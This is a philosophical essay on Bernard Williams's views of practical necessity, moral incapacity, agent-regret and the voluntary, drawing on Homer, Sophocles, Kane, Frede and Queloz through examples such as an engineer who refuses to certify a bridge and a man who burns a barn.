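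Luther's case is more interesting for Williams's purposes. Black removes Jones's alternatives but has nothing to do with why Jones acts, so he is easy to ignore. Luther's convictions removed his alternatives and were also his reason for taking his stand. Williams discusses cases of this kind in the fifth section of the Kansas lecture, though he doesn't mention Luther.

### Where "I must" comes from

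Suppose Ruth is an engineer, and her boss asks her to sign a certificate saying that a new footbridge is safe. She has seen cracks in the welds. The cracks may never cause any harm, and she will probably lose her job if she refuses. She lies awake thinking about it and concludes that she can't sign.

Concluding that she can't sign is stronger than concluding that she ought not to. She could decide that refusing was best and still feel that signing was a possible, if shabby, alternative. When she says that she can't, she means that refusing is the only thing she can do. Williams calls this a conclusion of practical necessity.

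Williams's *Practical Necessity* (1981) finds the same idea in ordinary deliberation, in Kant's moral agent and in Sophocles' heroes, and suggests that the last two have more in common than people often think. Ajax, for example, concludes that he can't go on living after what he has done, though no moral rule requires him to die.

Kant thought that a "must" of this kind expressed a reason that did not depend on any desire. He believed that only morality, based on reason alone, could supply such reasons, so he took all practical necessity to be moral. He therefore said that people act with true freedom only when they act for the sake of duty. Russell lists something similar among the features of the morality system, which treats only moral obligations as able to bind a person in this way.

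Williams doubts that many people now believe Kant's account. He agrees that there are conclusions of practical necessity, but thinks they come from projects that are essential to the person who reaches them. Ruth became an engineer to build things that people could trust with their lives. If she gave that up, she would have no reason to go on, though Williams adds that she might go on anyway.

In people who have been well brought up, many such projects fit with ethical considerations or express them. But not everyone's do, and a person may not know which of his do. Williams remarks that never having to find out is one form of moral luck. Roman Altshuler, in Perry and Herrera's *The Moral Philosophy of Bernard Williams* (2013), imagines someone who cannot refuse a request from his beloved, even when it means embezzling from the orphanage in his care. A year later he finds the beloved too demanding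 and cares about the orphans instead.

Altshuler uses this example to ask why a person's deepest projects should ever have the authority to outweigh moral demands. This is a good question for Williams, who says elsewhere that they sometimes can. But it does not count against his account of "must", which describes what people express when they use the word and does not imply that they are right to act on it.

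### What "I can't" rules out

Williams holds that "I can't sign" implies something about what will happen, so it is not just an emphatic way of saying "I ought not to". If Ruth is right that she can't sign the certificate, her colleagues can count on her not signing it intentionally. She might still sign it by accident, if her boss slipped it into a pile of holiday forms.

This distinguishes practical necessity from a limit on her powers. If her hand were paralysed, she could not sign by accident either. Williams's general rule is that anything a person could do unintentionally is within her powers. One complication he notes is that nobody can commit murder unintentionally, but that is only because of what the word means, and people do kill unintentionally. Another is that a person can manage some feats only if she doesn't know what she is about to do, because she would otherwise be too scared.

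The way Ruth comes to know that she can't sign also differs from the way she would learn that her hand was paralysed. She would take paralysis into account before deciding anything, whereas her "can't" results from deciding and expresses an intention. Williams says that it takes account of everything available to her, "including this very deliberation".

Williams returned to the subject in *Moral Incapacity* (1993), which is about the kind of incapacity we mean when we say, usually as a compliment, that someone was not capable of doing something. Sometimes we mean that it would never have occurred to them. This may be a virtue or a failing, such as "a kind of feebleness". Ruth's case is different, because she thought about signing for most of the night.

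In that paper Williams separates moral incapacities from psychological ones. Someone psychologically incapable of doing something would fail if he tried, while someone morally incapable of it will not try. As Altshuler explains, Williams also thinks that people discover their moral incapacities. Before that night Ruth may not have known that she could not sign, so her conclusion does not feel "up to her" the way a choice between rice pudding and crème brûlée does. She also cannot get rid of the incapacity when it becomes inconvenient, since "nothing one can lose at will is an incapacity".

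Craig Taylor offers a counterexample in which a revolutionary deliberates, decides to kill a man who has betrayed his group, and then finds that he cannot pull the trigger. This could be a moral incapacity, even though all his deliberation favoured shooting. Williams allows that the revolutionary need not have actually reasoned his way to "I can't", as long as he could have done so from dispositions he already had. That answer is reasonable if he had overlooked how much he cared about his old comrade, but it means that an observer may find it hard to tell a moral incapacity from a failure of nerve.

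### Other worlds, demons and threats

Ruth might have grown up caring only about money, in which case she would have signed. So Williams allows that there are possible worlds in which she signs on purpose. When she says that she can't, she implies only that she doesn't sign on purpose in any possible world where she has her present projects and the general conditions for acting on them exist.

Even Ruth's claim about the actual world needs a qualification. Suppose a demon scientist alters her brain while she is asleep, and she wakes up caring only about money. She goes to work and cheerfully signs the certificate. Williams thinks it would still be Ruth who signed it. Her conclusion depended on projects she no longer has, so it could not guarantee what she would do without them.

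Williams finds threats harder to deal with, and discusses them in his last note to the lecture. Suppose Ruth's boss tells her that if she doesn't sign, some men he knows will hurt her son. She signs, and does so intentionally, because people who give in to threats still choose. This shows that she *could* sign, and Williams admits she must have been wrong to say she couldn't, "as cynics are happy to point out". But he asks whether insisting that practical necessity should withstand every form of constraint sets the standard too high.

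It probably is. Altshuler cites Gary Watson's comparison with agoraphobics who manage to leave the house when it is on fire. Overcoming their incapacity in an emergency doesn't show that they could have gone out for milk the day before. The threat to Ruth's son makes refusing worse for her, but it also sets one of her essential projects against another, so that she can no longer act on both. The cynics would have a much better case if she had signed for a large bonus.

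### What Williams concludes

Dennett argues that "I had to" implies "I could do nothing else", yet people who say "I had to" in Luther's way are plainly accepting responsibility. So responsibility does not seem to require the ability to do otherwise, and compatibilists have less need to find a sense of "could have" that fits with determinism.

Williams is sympathetic, but doubts that the "could not" in "I could not do otherwise" denies what we assert when we blame someone by saying that she "could have" acted otherwise. He thinks the "could" of blame must refer to a possibility that was available to the person while she was deliberating, and that she could in principle have recognised in advance.

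Signing was a possibility of this kind for Ruth. When she began to think about it, the certificate was on her desk and nobody was going to stop her. She ruled it out only by deliberating. So perhaps she could have signed in the sense that matters to blame, but could not have in the sense that she and Luther had in mind. If so, neither case is a counterexample to the principle of alternative possibilities.

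Williams says it is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to settle whether a responsible person must have been able to act otherwise, because blame involves the fiction that the offender always had the right reasons available. So it is indeterminate what sort of "could" blame requires, which he thinks may explain why philosophers have had such trouble analysing that "could".

Williams is certain only that a person can accept responsibility for an act while knowing that she is not choosing between courses she will go on seeing as equally open. She may even accept it *because* she sees no alternative, as Luther did. Williams concludes that accepting responsibility has less to do with blame than people think. As further evidence, he mentions agent-regret, the regret people feel even for what they did unintentionally.

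This conclusion is about accepting responsibility, and people can accept responsibility that isn't theirs, as parents sometimes do for the crimes of their adult children. It also doesn't refute the consequence argument. But it raises a problem for anyone who uses that argument to show that nobody is to blame. They need "could" to mean the same thing in the principle of alternative possibilities as in the consequence argument, where it concerns what anyone was able to do given the laws of nature and the distant past. If Williams is right that blame has no definite "could" of its own, they can't simply assume that the two meanings match. As Ruth lay awake, her options would have looked the same to her whether or not the state of the world in the time of the dinosaurs had fixed her choice.

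Luther and Ruth both behaved admirably, and some philosophers think this affects our judgement. Susan Wolf, for example, argues that people who could not have done otherwise can deserve praise but not blame. Altshuler's example of an embezzler suggests that praise and blame do not differ so sharply. If the embezzler told the orphanage that he could not refuse his beloved anything, its trustees would hardly think this excused him. In *Practical Necessity*, in a passage that Altshuler quotes, Williams suggests that an action is perhaps never more fully a person's own than when it expresses his character. That applies to bad actions as well as good ones.

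Others doubt that Luther was incapable of backing down. Michael Clark (1999), in *Moral Incapacity and Deliberation*, asks whether he was avowing a genuine moral incapacity. Ton van den Beld, whose argument Altshuler reports, points out that Luther is also supposed to have said "God help me". Van den Beld infers that people need help to abide by such necessities, which are therefore principles that they actively endorse. But a man who had defied the Church had other reasons to ask for God's help. And if Luther could have recanted, his case would no longer be a counterexample, but he would be no less responsible.

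### Kane's reply

Kane is willing to grant that Luther could not have done otherwise, that his act was determined, and that he was still responsible for it. But Kane holds that Luther was responsible only to the extent that he had formed his own character and motives through earlier struggles in which he could have chosen differently.

Kane derives this from a requirement he calls ultimate responsibility. To be ultimately responsible for an act, a person must be responsible for anything that was sufficient to bring it about. If Luther's character and motives were sufficient, he must be at least partly responsible for having them, through his past choices. Kane compares this to Aristotle's view that a man responsible for wicked acts that flow from his character must once have been responsible for forming it. But if Luther's character at twenty was also sufficient for the choices he made then,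 he must have been responsible for that character too, and so on without end. The regress stops only if some of his choices had no sufficient cause, and these are the torn decisions that Kane thinks must be undetermined.

Kane stresses that this argument never mentions the ability to do otherwise. It concerns where our characters came from. He therefore needs neither the principle of alternative possibilities nor a special reading of "could". He can accept everything Williams says about practical necessity, but they disagree about what makes a character someone's own.

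Cases of manipulation support Kane. Kane's *Free Will and the Dialectic of Selfhood* (2009) discusses novels such as *Brave New World*, in which people can do whatever they want, but only because others have conditioned them since birth to want what they can have. If German princes hoping to weaken Rome had secretly conditioned Luther from boyhood to defy it, he would have said the same words just as sincerely, but it would be natural to hold the princes responsible.

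Williams's own demon raises the same difficulty. When Ruth wakes up greedy and signs the certificate, her act expresses the character she now has. If that is enough to make an act her own, signing seems to be as much hers as refusing would have been. Yet few people who knew about the demon would blame her. So how a person came by her character apparently matters, and Williams's remarks about practical necessity don't explain why.

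It does not follow that the process has to be undetermined, as Kane requires. The princes and the demon bypass a person's own judgement, whereas the real Luther spent years reading, praying and arguing, and his convictions grew out of what he found. They would seem to be his own even if someone proved that a man with his mind and his books was bound to end up with them. Dennett takes this kind of view of moral competence in general. In a reply quoted in *A Libertarian Response to Dennett and Harris on Free Will* (Lemos, 2017), he says that a person who was lucky in birth and upbringing can still take "partial credit" for what he has made of them, though not "Ultimate credit, whatever that might be". Lemos sides with Kane, and holds that people deserve praise or blame only if some of the acts that formed their characters were undetermined.

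Kane's strongest point is that without such acts, nobody could ever have made himself different from what he is. But his condition has an odd result in ordinary cases. Suppose Ruth had honest parents and good teachers, and was never seriously tempted to cut corners, so that no torn decision lies behind her refusal to sign. Kane would have to say that she is not ultimately responsible for refusing. Her colleagues might agree that she had been fortunate, but they would still think that the refusal was hers. Even if the firm sacked her for it, she would be very unlikely to say that her upbringing had left her no choice.

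## Can people be responsible for what they did not intend?

Ruth deliberately refused to sign, so it is easy to see the refusal as hers. But people also feel responsible for things they never meant to do. Williams's best-known example, from "Moral Luck" (1976), is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. *Is Agent-Regret Rational?* (Sussman 2014) adds that the driver is sober, attentive and keeping to a safe speed when the child darts out in front of him.

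Everyone who sees the accident will be sorry that it happened. The driver will also feel what Williams calls agent-regret, which nobody else can feel, because he is the one who killed the child. A passenger in the cab may be just as shocked and may regret the child's death, but he can't regret having killed her. The passenger probably won't feel that he owes the parents anything, while the driver may badly want to do something for them, even though he knows that nothing could make up for their loss.

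His friends will tell him that it wasn't his fault, and Williams thinks they are right to try to comfort him. But suppose he agreed at once, said that evening that it was terribly sad but he had been watching his speed and nobody could have stopped in time, and then turned on the football. Everything he said would be true, yet his friends would start to wonder about him, because he would be looking at the death as the passenger does, as one of the sad things that happened that day. The driver killed the child without intending to, and in *Shame and Necessity*, Williams argues that nobody could divide a life neatly into what he does intentionally and what merely happens to him.

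### Is agent-regret a mistake?

Sussman describes agent-regret as distress about the bad consequences of acts for which we are causally but not morally responsible. Described this way, agent-regret can look irrational, because the driver seems to reproach himself while knowing that he doesn't deserve it.

In 2015, Simon Blackburn drew on Adam Smith to argue, against Williams, that the case does not threaten our moral concepts. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Smith discusses a humane man who kills someone by accident, without the least negligence. Smith calls him "piacular" rather than guilty, using an old religious word for someone who has to atone. In pagan religion, a person who stepped on consecrated ground without realising it still had to atone. Smith thinks that nature has given us a similar feeling about one another's lives. He calls this feeling a "fallacious sense of guilt"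 and thinks it makes us careful not to harm people even by accident.

On this view there is nothing puzzling about the driver. He isn't to blame, he feels dreadful, and it is good that people are made to feel this way. This fully answers anyone who thinks the case proves the driver guilty, but Williams does not think it proves that. He claims only that our responsibility for what we do extends beyond what we meant to do. Smith's piacular man, who has to atone for an accident, is a good example.

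They disagree about the word "fallacious". The driver would be mistaken to believe that he was guilty, and his friends should talk him out of that belief. But agent-regret requires only the belief that he killed a child, which is true, and which he would still hold after his friends had persuaded him that he was blameless.

This leaves other people with a practical problem, because blaming the driver wrongs him, but to keep telling him that it had nothing to do with him is to say something he knows is false. *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* argues that we should look for responses that don't blame him but recognise that people understand themselves partly through the particular things they have done. It suggests learning from tort law, which deals with compensation for harm, and from restorative justice, in which those who caused a harm and those who suffered it try to repair it together.

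### Four elements of responsibility

Williams finds the same mixture of ideas in Homer. Near the end of the *Odyssey*, Odysseus and his son Telemachus are fighting the suitors who have taken over their house. Father and son have locked the weapons in a storeroom, but the suitors start putting on armour and handing out spears. Odysseus wonders who opened the storeroom. Telemachus says that he left the door ajar by mistake and that nobody else is to blame.

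Telemachus did not intend the suitors to get the weapons, but he caused it by leaving a door open. His state of mind was normal, since people forget to close doors all the time. If anyone has to make up for the mistake, it is Telemachus. He calls himself *aitios*, a Greek word that means both that he was the cause and that any complaint should be addressed to him.

In the *Iliad*, Agamemnon says that he was not *aitios*. As commander of the Greek army he had taken Briseis, a captive woman, from Achilles, who then refused to fight, with disastrous results. Agamemnon says that Zeus, Fate and a Fury had sent a madness on him. He took Briseis himself and meant to keep her, and he doesn't claim that it was an accident. His excuse is that he was not in his normal state of mind. Even so, he offers Achilles a great many gifts, which shows he accepts that it is his business to put things right.

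Williams takes four elements from these two stories: cause (someone has brought about something bad), intention (he did or did not intend it), state (he was or was not in a normal state of mind) and response (it may be up to him to make amends). He also builds his modest definition of a voluntary act from intention and state. Every idea of responsibility combines all four elements, though in different ways.

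Sophocles' play *Ajax* combines them differently from either story in Homer. The Greek leaders have awarded the dead Achilles' armour to Odysseus, and Ajax, who thinks he deserved it, sets out at night to murder them. The goddess Athena drives him mad, and he slaughters the army's sheep and cattle, believing they are his enemies. Unlike Agamemnon's madness, which changed what he wanted to do, Ajax's changes only what he sees. He causes the slaughter in an abnormal state of mind and without intending to kill animals. Nobody asks him for compensation. The response comes from Ajax himself, who concludes that a man like him can't live after making himself so ridiculous, and falls on his sword.

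A modern court would care most that Ajax set out to murder his commanders, which is the part of the story that bothers him least. Williams does not recommend Ajax's suicide. He points out that in a play by Euripides, Heracles does something far worse, killing his own children in a fit of madness, yet lets his friend Theseus talk him out of suicide. But Williams thinks someone can sensibly conclude that what he did unintentionally has destroyed his reason for going on, and that this conclusion need not come from an exaggerated fear of looking foolish.

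Oedipus does not even have the excuse of madness. He kills a stranger at a crossroads and later marries the widowed queen of Thebes. Years afterwards he discovers that the stranger was his father and the queen is his mother. He caused both things in a normal state of mind, but never intended to kill his father or marry his mother. He responds by blinding himself. In a later play, *Oedipus at Colonus*, he has come to think this punishment excessive, and says that he "suffered" his deeds more than he acted them.

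Williams reads this as Oedipus's attempt to come to terms with what his deeds have meant for his life. The terrible thing that happened to Oedipus is "that he has brought it about". He had briefly hoped that someone else had killed the old king. If that had been true, the king would still be dead, but Oedipus's life would be entirely different. Williams thinks modern audiences understand the horror of the discovery without believing in curses, because they know there is "an authority exercised by what one has done", whether or not one intended it.

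Smith also discusses Oedipus, and says that his distress consists entirely of a fallacious sense of guilt. This seems wrong. Even if someone convinced Oedipus that he was completely innocent, as he more or less believes by the time he reaches Colonus, he would still have killed his father and had four children with his mother.

### Why no combination is the correct one

Williams thinks some very obvious facts explain why every society needs the four elements. People everywhere do things that have effects, and they intend only some of those effects. Other people suffer from the effects and want something done about it. They also want to know what the person intended, if only to understand what happened. If Telemachus had left the door open on purpose, he would have been on the suitors' side. Anyone who has to live with a man who has behaved strangely will also want to know whether he is usually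 like that.

These facts don't determine how much weight each element should have. Cause comes first, since without it there is nobody to hold responsible. A scapegoat, for example, is only a substitute for the person responsible. Modern law makes exceptions, such as holding an employer liable for what his employees did, but Williams thinks the employer accepted that responsibility in advance by going into the business. Much else is open, including what counts as causing something, how odd a state of mind has to be before it excuses someone, and who may demand what from whom.

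Ancient Athenians believed that a killing, intended or not, polluted the city, and that the city could remove the pollution only by executing or banishing the killer. A set of model speeches from the fifth century BC shows how lawyers argued under these conditions. A young man is practising the javelin when a boy runs into its path and is killed. Everyone agrees that it was an accident, but the court still has to decide who caused the death. The thrower's side argues that the boy caused it himself. The other young men threw their javelins too, they say, and hit nobody because nobody ran in the way. The boy's father answers that the two caused it jointly, and that his son has already suffered his share of the penalty by dying.

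This is ingenious, and Williams says it seems very remote only to people who are thinking of criminal law and have forgotten about compensation. He describes an American case in which a railway guard pushed a passenger onto a moving train. The passenger dropped a parcel, which turned out to contain fireworks. They exploded and knocked over some scales at the other end of the platform, and the scales injured a woman, who sued the railway. Nobody supposed the guard had intended any of this, and Williams says the question was what his action had caused.

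Williams's example supports his point less than he suggests. The woman in the case, *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), lost. New York's highest court held, by four votes to three, that the guard had done her no wrong, because nobody could have foreseen that pushing a passenger would endanger someone standing so far away. The judges therefore required more than a causal link, though they didn't ask what the guard had intended. Williams is still right that courts regularly make people pay for harm they never meant to do.

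A defender of modern morality can object that people may owe compensation without deserving blame. A railway may have to pay an injured passenger without anyone thinking it wicked, and Agamemnon hands over his gifts while denying that he was to blame. On this objection, Williams has shown only that people can *owe* something for what they did not intend, whereas moral responsibility is narrower and concerns what they deserve blame for.

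Williams would ask what this narrower idea means. If it means that we should blame people only for what they did intentionally and in a normal state of mind, it is one more way of combining the four elements, and Homer already had those elements. If it means something deeper, Williams doubts that anyone can say what. This is a good answer, but it concedes more to his opponent than he might like, because a society that stopped executing people for accidents would have improved greatly even if it had invented no new concept. Williams accepts that there have been such improvements. He admits that without the belief in pollution the Athenian penalty would be unjust, and says that the Greeks themselves came to find it unreasonable. He denies only that we have discovered the one combination that all the others were leading up to.

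### What were the Greeks supposed to lack?

Williams calls the scholars who see progress from the Greeks' ideas of responsibility to ours "progressivists". One of them, the German classicist Bruno Snell, held that Homer's people did not even see themselves as making their own decisions. He argued this partly from vocabulary. Homer has no word for the soul of a living person or for the living body as a whole, because *soma*, the later word for the body, means a corpse in his poems. He has words for limbs, and for things like the *thumos*, the "spirit" in which people feel and think. Snell concluded that the early Greeks saw a human being as a collection of parts.

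Williams replies that Snell overlooked the person. When Priam goes to the Greek camp to recover his son Hector's body, he asks whether Achilles has cut it to pieces. He wants the body to be whole because Hector was whole. Similarly, a *thumos* can't think unless somebody is thinking with it. Snell found no word for the soul and assumed that nothing else could unify a person.

Snell also pointed out that the gods often intervene when a hero is making up his mind. But they don't always, and when they do, they usually give him a reason. In the first book of the *Iliad*, Achilles is wondering whether to kill Agamemnon when Athena seizes him by the hair and asks him to hold back. He answers that it is better to obey the gods, because they listen to those who do. He has decided for a reason, though only a goddess could have given it to him. Williams adds an argument he calls embarrassingly simple.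 Homer's gods also make decisions, without another god prompting them, so Homer must have known what it is to decide for oneself.

The missing words prove equally little. Homer has no noun for "intention", but he can say that Diomedes threw a spear at a man and missed him deliberately. He has no verb that means only "decide", but he describes people who wonder what to do, reach a conclusion and act on it. When Odysseus crawls ashore naked and exhausted, he considers whether to spend the night by the river, where he may freeze, or in the woods, where wild animals may eat him. He chooses the woods and covers himself with leaves. Homer's characters can also restrain themselves. Odysseus wants to kill the maids who sleep with the suitors, but strikes himself on the chest and tells his heart to bear it.

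Arthur Adkins, a later classicist, argued that Homer's heroes cared overwhelmingly about their own success and what others thought of it. Williams thinks Adkins misunderstood shame. If shame were only the fear of being found out, the Achilles of the *Iliad* might have crept out at night to take the treasure he had proudly refused, which would be completely out of character. The princess Nausicaa worries that people will gossip if they see her with a handsome stranger, but she also shares their standard, since she says she would think badly of any girl who behaved like that.

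Williams suspects that the critics who think the Greeks lacked a will are looking for one that serves only the motive of duty. Homer has no such concept. Plato took a step towards it when he divided the soul into parts and set reason, which aims at the good, over desire. Williams thinks this began a bad habit of describing how the mind works in terms that make sense only from an ethical point of view.

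Williams thinks the idea of weakness of will still suffers from this habit. A married man is trying to end an affair but keeps going back to his lover. If he stays with his wife, he will probably look back on those meetings as moments of weakness. If he ends up living with his lover, he may see them as the first signs of what he really wanted. Williams concludes that "weakness" is part of the story the man later tells about his life, not the name of a special kind of event in his mind.

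### The historians on the origin of the will

Historians of philosophy have mostly asked when anyone first had the *concept* of a will, which is a different question. Nobody doubts that Aristotle thought people could choose, but Nielsen, in *Aristotle*, quotes Alasdair MacIntyre's verdict that Aristotle had no concept of the will, "like every other pre-Christian author". Terence Irwin says that such verdicts depend on philosophical questions as much as on the texts. Those who deny that the Greeks had the concept agree that Greek philosophers explained choice by beliefs and desires, but say that these fall short of a will. To decide whether they are right, one has to know what a will is supposed to add to beliefs and desires.

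Irwin mentions the intellectualist view of Socrates and the Stoics, on which a person's choice between two courses depends only on which she believes to be better. If a will has to be able to go against such beliefs, philosophers who held this view had no concept of one, and neither do many modern philosophers.

Frede (2011), in *A Free Will*, gives the fullest history, and finds no mention of a free will in Greek literature from Homer until long after Aristotle. Earlier scholars had noticed this, but W. D. Ross still assumed that Aristotle shared "the plain man's belief in free will". Frede thinks Ross confused two beliefs. Most people believe that they are sometimes responsible for what they do, because nobody forced them and they wanted to do it. The belief in a free will is a philosophical theory about why they are responsible, and Aristotle held people responsible without it.

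Frede's main evidence is Aristotle's account of people who act against their better judgement. A man who has given up sweets eats one when offered it. Aristotle says that the man acted against his choice, out of appetite, because he had failed over many years to train his appetites, whereas a later philosopher might say that the man's will chose to give in. Aristotle also distinguishes acts for which we can hold someone responsible from acts done under force or through ignorance. He applies this distinction to children and even to domestic animals, which on his view do not choose.

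According to Frede, the notion of a free will first appears in Epictetus, a Stoic who had been a slave. Bobzien (2012), reviewing Frede's book, dates this to the first century AD and says that much of his account up to that point agrees with other recent work. The main rival view was Albrecht Dihle's, which credited Augustine, some three centuries later. Blackson (2025), in *Epictetus, the Early Stoics, and Frede's Argument for the First Notion*, argues that Frede has misunderstood what Epictetus thought people choose. Frede interprets Epictetus as saying that they choose whether to assent to an impression that prompts them to act, whereas Blackson reads him as saying that they choose whether to exercise their ability to use their impressions.

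### How much depends on the history?

Frede's history supports Williams on an important point. If the Greeks held one another responsible for centuries before anyone had thought of a free will, the practice can't depend on people having that idea. This is true whether the idea came from Epictetus or Augustine, and even if the history contains a few mistakes about Homer.

But it doesn't follow that the idea is unnecessary. People cooked for thousands of years without knowing any chemistry, yet chemistry explains what they were doing. A libertarian can likewise say that Telemachus had a free will and Homer had no theory of it. To answer her, Williams needs his other arguments, that choice is compatible with scientific explanation and that nobody can say what a deeper will would add. Neither those arguments nor the example of the lorry driver depends on the Greeks.

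Williams also says our response to Greek tragedy is almost enough to show that we share more of the Greeks' ethical ideas than progressivists allow. This is weaker evidence, because a spectator who thinks Oedipus is completely innocent and is torturing himself over nothing may still find the play unbearable.

Frede's history gives less support to Williams's account of *why* people came to want a free will. Williams traces the demand mainly to a wish that blame should be perfectly just. In Frede's account, the idea began as a reply to fears about who controlled the world. Many people in late antiquity believed that hostile planetary gods, or a foolish creator, controlled human lives and might prevent anyone from living well. Calling the will free meant that no such power could stop a person from making the choices she needed to make. Frede compares this with the freedom of a citizen who is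 neither a slave nor the subject of a tyrant. This freedom did not require choices to be undetermined, since the Stoics believed in fate. According to Bobzien, Frede finds only one ancient philosopher, Alexander of Aphrodisias, who thought that a free person must be able to choose either way in exactly the same circumstances.

Williams can answer that he is describing the modern demand, and that an idea may begin in fear of the planets and survive because it makes blame seem fair. That is possible, but Epicurus is harder to explain this way. He lived about four centuries before Epictetus and taught that the aim of life is pleasure, so the morality system Williams describes owes nothing to him. Yet Frede reports that Epicurus was already anxious to deny that an endless chain of earlier causes fixes everything we do, because then nothing would really depend on us.

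## What makes an act voluntary, in ethics and in law?

Courts routinely decide whether something depended on a defendant, and they do so without tracing the endless chain of causes that worried Epicurus. They ask, among other things, whether he acted voluntarily. Williams thinks this question usually has a fairly simple answer, and that philosophers go wrong when they look for a deeper one.

### Williams's definition

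Suppose Colin burns down his brother's barn. He might have knocked over a lantern in the dark, or walked in his sleep and dropped a match in the hay. Someone might have threatened to hurt his daughter unless he started a fire. Or he might have done it out of revenge, because their father left the farm to his brother.

Williams (1995), in *Voluntary acts and responsible agents*, first distinguishes what people do from what happens to them. If some men throw you through a window, that happens to you, even if you asked them to do it. Williams requires an action to show some degree of control, so he does not count the jerk of your leg when a doctor taps your knee, though some would call it a reflex action. Sleepwalkers can show this control and act for a purpose. Williams quotes the scene in which Lady Macbeth, fast asleep with her eyes open, rubs her hands as if she were washing them.

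Williams usually defines a voluntary act as one that a person does intentionally and in a normal state of mind. His more careful version requires that what the person does be an intentional aspect of an action with "no inherent or deliberative defect".

Williams speaks of an aspect because a person may intend only some of what he does in a single action. If Colin knocks over the lantern while crossing the barn and the barn burns down, he crossed it voluntarily but did not burn it down voluntarily. A defect is anything that seriously distorts a person's deliberation or prevents it from guiding him, such as hypnosis, delusion or extreme passion. Williams chose a vague word on purpose, and says it is sometimes unclear "for evaluative reasons" whether an action is defective. If Colin lit the match minutes after reading the will, people might disagree about whether his rage excused him. Part of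 their disagreement would be about how much self-control to expect from a man in his position, which a brain scan could not settle.

On this definition, Colin acts voluntarily whether he burns the barn for revenge or to protect his daughter, although hardly anyone would blame him in the second case.

### Why Williams calls the idea superficial

In *Shame and Necessity*, Williams calls the idea of the voluntary "essentially superficial". People can extend or contract it. If a society decided that drunkenness was an abnormal state of mind, for instance, fewer acts would count as voluntary. But he thinks the idea "can hardly be deepened at all". Deepening it would mean looking behind Colin's intention for something that made the intention truly his own. Williams says that anyone who pushes the question too far will end up with an everyday scepticism, which he considers "entirely justified" because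 it comes from honest experience of human affairs.

Williams compares the free-will problem to the problem of evil, which is how a good and all-powerful God could allow so much suffering. People who never expected the world to be good suffer as much as anyone, but they don't have this problem to solve. Similarly, he says, free will is a problem only for people who think they can deepen the idea of the voluntary.

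This is a plausible account of where the problem comes from, but it doesn't show that the expectation is wrong. A person with good reasons to believe in God ought to find suffering puzzling. Likewise, if there are good reasons to think that blame requires more than an intention and a normal state of mind, Colin's history ought to puzzle us. Williams says little in *Shame and Necessity* to rule out such reasons. Queloz (2022) tries to supply the missing argument in *The Essential Superficiality of the Voluntary and the Moralization of Psychology*.

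### Deep concepts, and Libet's experiment

Queloz first explains that deepening the concept of the voluntary means separating a person's will completely from everything outside it, including upbringing, temperament and luck. You can usually recognise a deep concept by the evidence its users ask for. They may know that Colin was awake, had planned the fire all week and meant to destroy the barn, and still wonder whether he burned it down *voluntarily*.

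Descartes had a deep concept of the voluntary. He thought that the soul moves the body by acting on the pineal gland, a small organ in the brain, and that nothing outside the soul acts on its volitions. He also thought the will could master the emotions, and once urged Elisabeth of Bohemia to see the good in her uncle's beheading. Williams noticed that this theory makes the pineal gland the only part of your body that responds directly to your will, even though you can't move it at will.

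A deep concept of the voluntary need not involve a soul. Someone might call an act voluntary only if it expresses traits the person voluntarily acquired, or only if the person can deliberate about all their motives and get rid of any they reject. Williams called the hope of such total control a "hopeless fantasy".

Queloz's best-known example is an experiment that Benjamin Libet and his colleagues published in 1983. Volunteers with electrodes on their scalps watched a spot move round a clock face and flicked a wrist whenever they felt like it. Afterwards, they reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. On average, this awareness came about a fifth of a second before the muscle moved. But the readiness potential, a characteristic change in the brain's electrical activity, had begun about a third of a second before that. Some people concluded that the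 volunteers' brains had decided before they did, and that the movements were therefore not voluntary.

Nobody doubted that Libet's volunteers were awake, meant to flick their wrists and could take as long as they liked, which makes the movements voluntary by ordinary standards. They count as involuntary only if a voluntary act has to begin in a will that no earlier brain activity has set going. Libet's timings don't show that the volunteers' intentions had no effect, since an intention can have causes in the brain and still lead to the movement. Libet thought the conscious will might still veto a movement that the brain was already preparing. Queloz compares this with the Stoic view of reason as a gatekeeper that must assent to an impression before it can lead to action.

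### Why people need the idea at all

Williams holds that every society needs both distinctions in his definition, if only to know what to expect from people. Queloz points out that needing two distinctions is not a reason to combine them. Anyone who understands "car" and "outdoors" could form the concept of an "outcar", a car that is outdoors, but nobody has any use for it.

The need to predict behaviour can't explain the combination. Lady Macbeth's attendant has often seen her rub her hands and can expect to see it again, but that doesn't make the rubbing voluntary. A cautious woman who once in her life bets a month's wages on a horse does so voluntarily, even if everyone knows she will never do it again.

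Queloz suggests that people combine the distinctions partly for the sake of fairness. Luck affects the results of an act. As a medieval proverb puts it, a stone belongs to the devil once it has left the hand. If blame depended only on results, two men who dropped matches in the hay might deserve very different amounts of blame just because one of them did it on a windy night. It is fairer to blame people for what they intend while they are able to think, because that is the part of their conduct they control most.

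The other reason is that people want to plan their lives. Colin can stay out of prison by deciding not to commit arson. If he could go to prison for anything his movements happened to bring about, he would not know how to stay out.

A superficial concept serves both purposes, and it can allow for degrees, since a man may be half asleep or only slightly drunk. It also lets people explain a voluntary act without making it seem less voluntary. Suppose a woman gives up her job when she marries because everyone she grew up with thought wives should. Queloz can say that she did it voluntarily, and then ask how she came to want it and whether it was good for her. He cites Étienne de La Boétie's sixteenth-century essay on voluntary servitude, and says that critics of a society often need to explain why people's servitude really *is* voluntary. Someone with a deep concept would have to say that such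 servitude looked less voluntary as they explained it more fully.

### Does a threat make an act involuntary?

Queloz disagrees with Williams about threats. He adds a condition to the definition, so that a person acts voluntarily only to the extent that nobody is coercing him. He argues that the concept is meant to pick out the acts that are most under a person's control, and that Colin has little control if he burns the barn to save his daughter. The intention he carries out is really the blackmailer's. Williams replies, in effect, that coercion is a topic for "the theory of freedom" and not for the theory of action. He agrees that a threat can excuse someone, but denies that an act must be involuntary to be excused.

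Lawyers use "voluntary" in a broad sense and a narrow one, and Williams's definition falls between them. *Voluntary Act*, a section of a criminal law textbook, explains that when lawyers call an act under duress involuntary, they mean only that the person faced an extremely hard choice and does not deserve punishment. To decide whether the person performed an act at all, they use the narrow sense, which the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin defined as a "movement of the body which follows our volition".

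| How the barn burned down | Narrow legal sense | Williams | Queloz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colin had a seizure and his arm knocked over a lantern | Not voluntary | Not voluntary | Not voluntary |
| Colin lit the hay because he had an insane delusion about what was in it | Voluntary | Not voluntary | Not voluntary |
| Colin lit it because a man threatened his daughter | Voluntary | Voluntary | Not voluntary |
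| Colin lit it for revenge | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |

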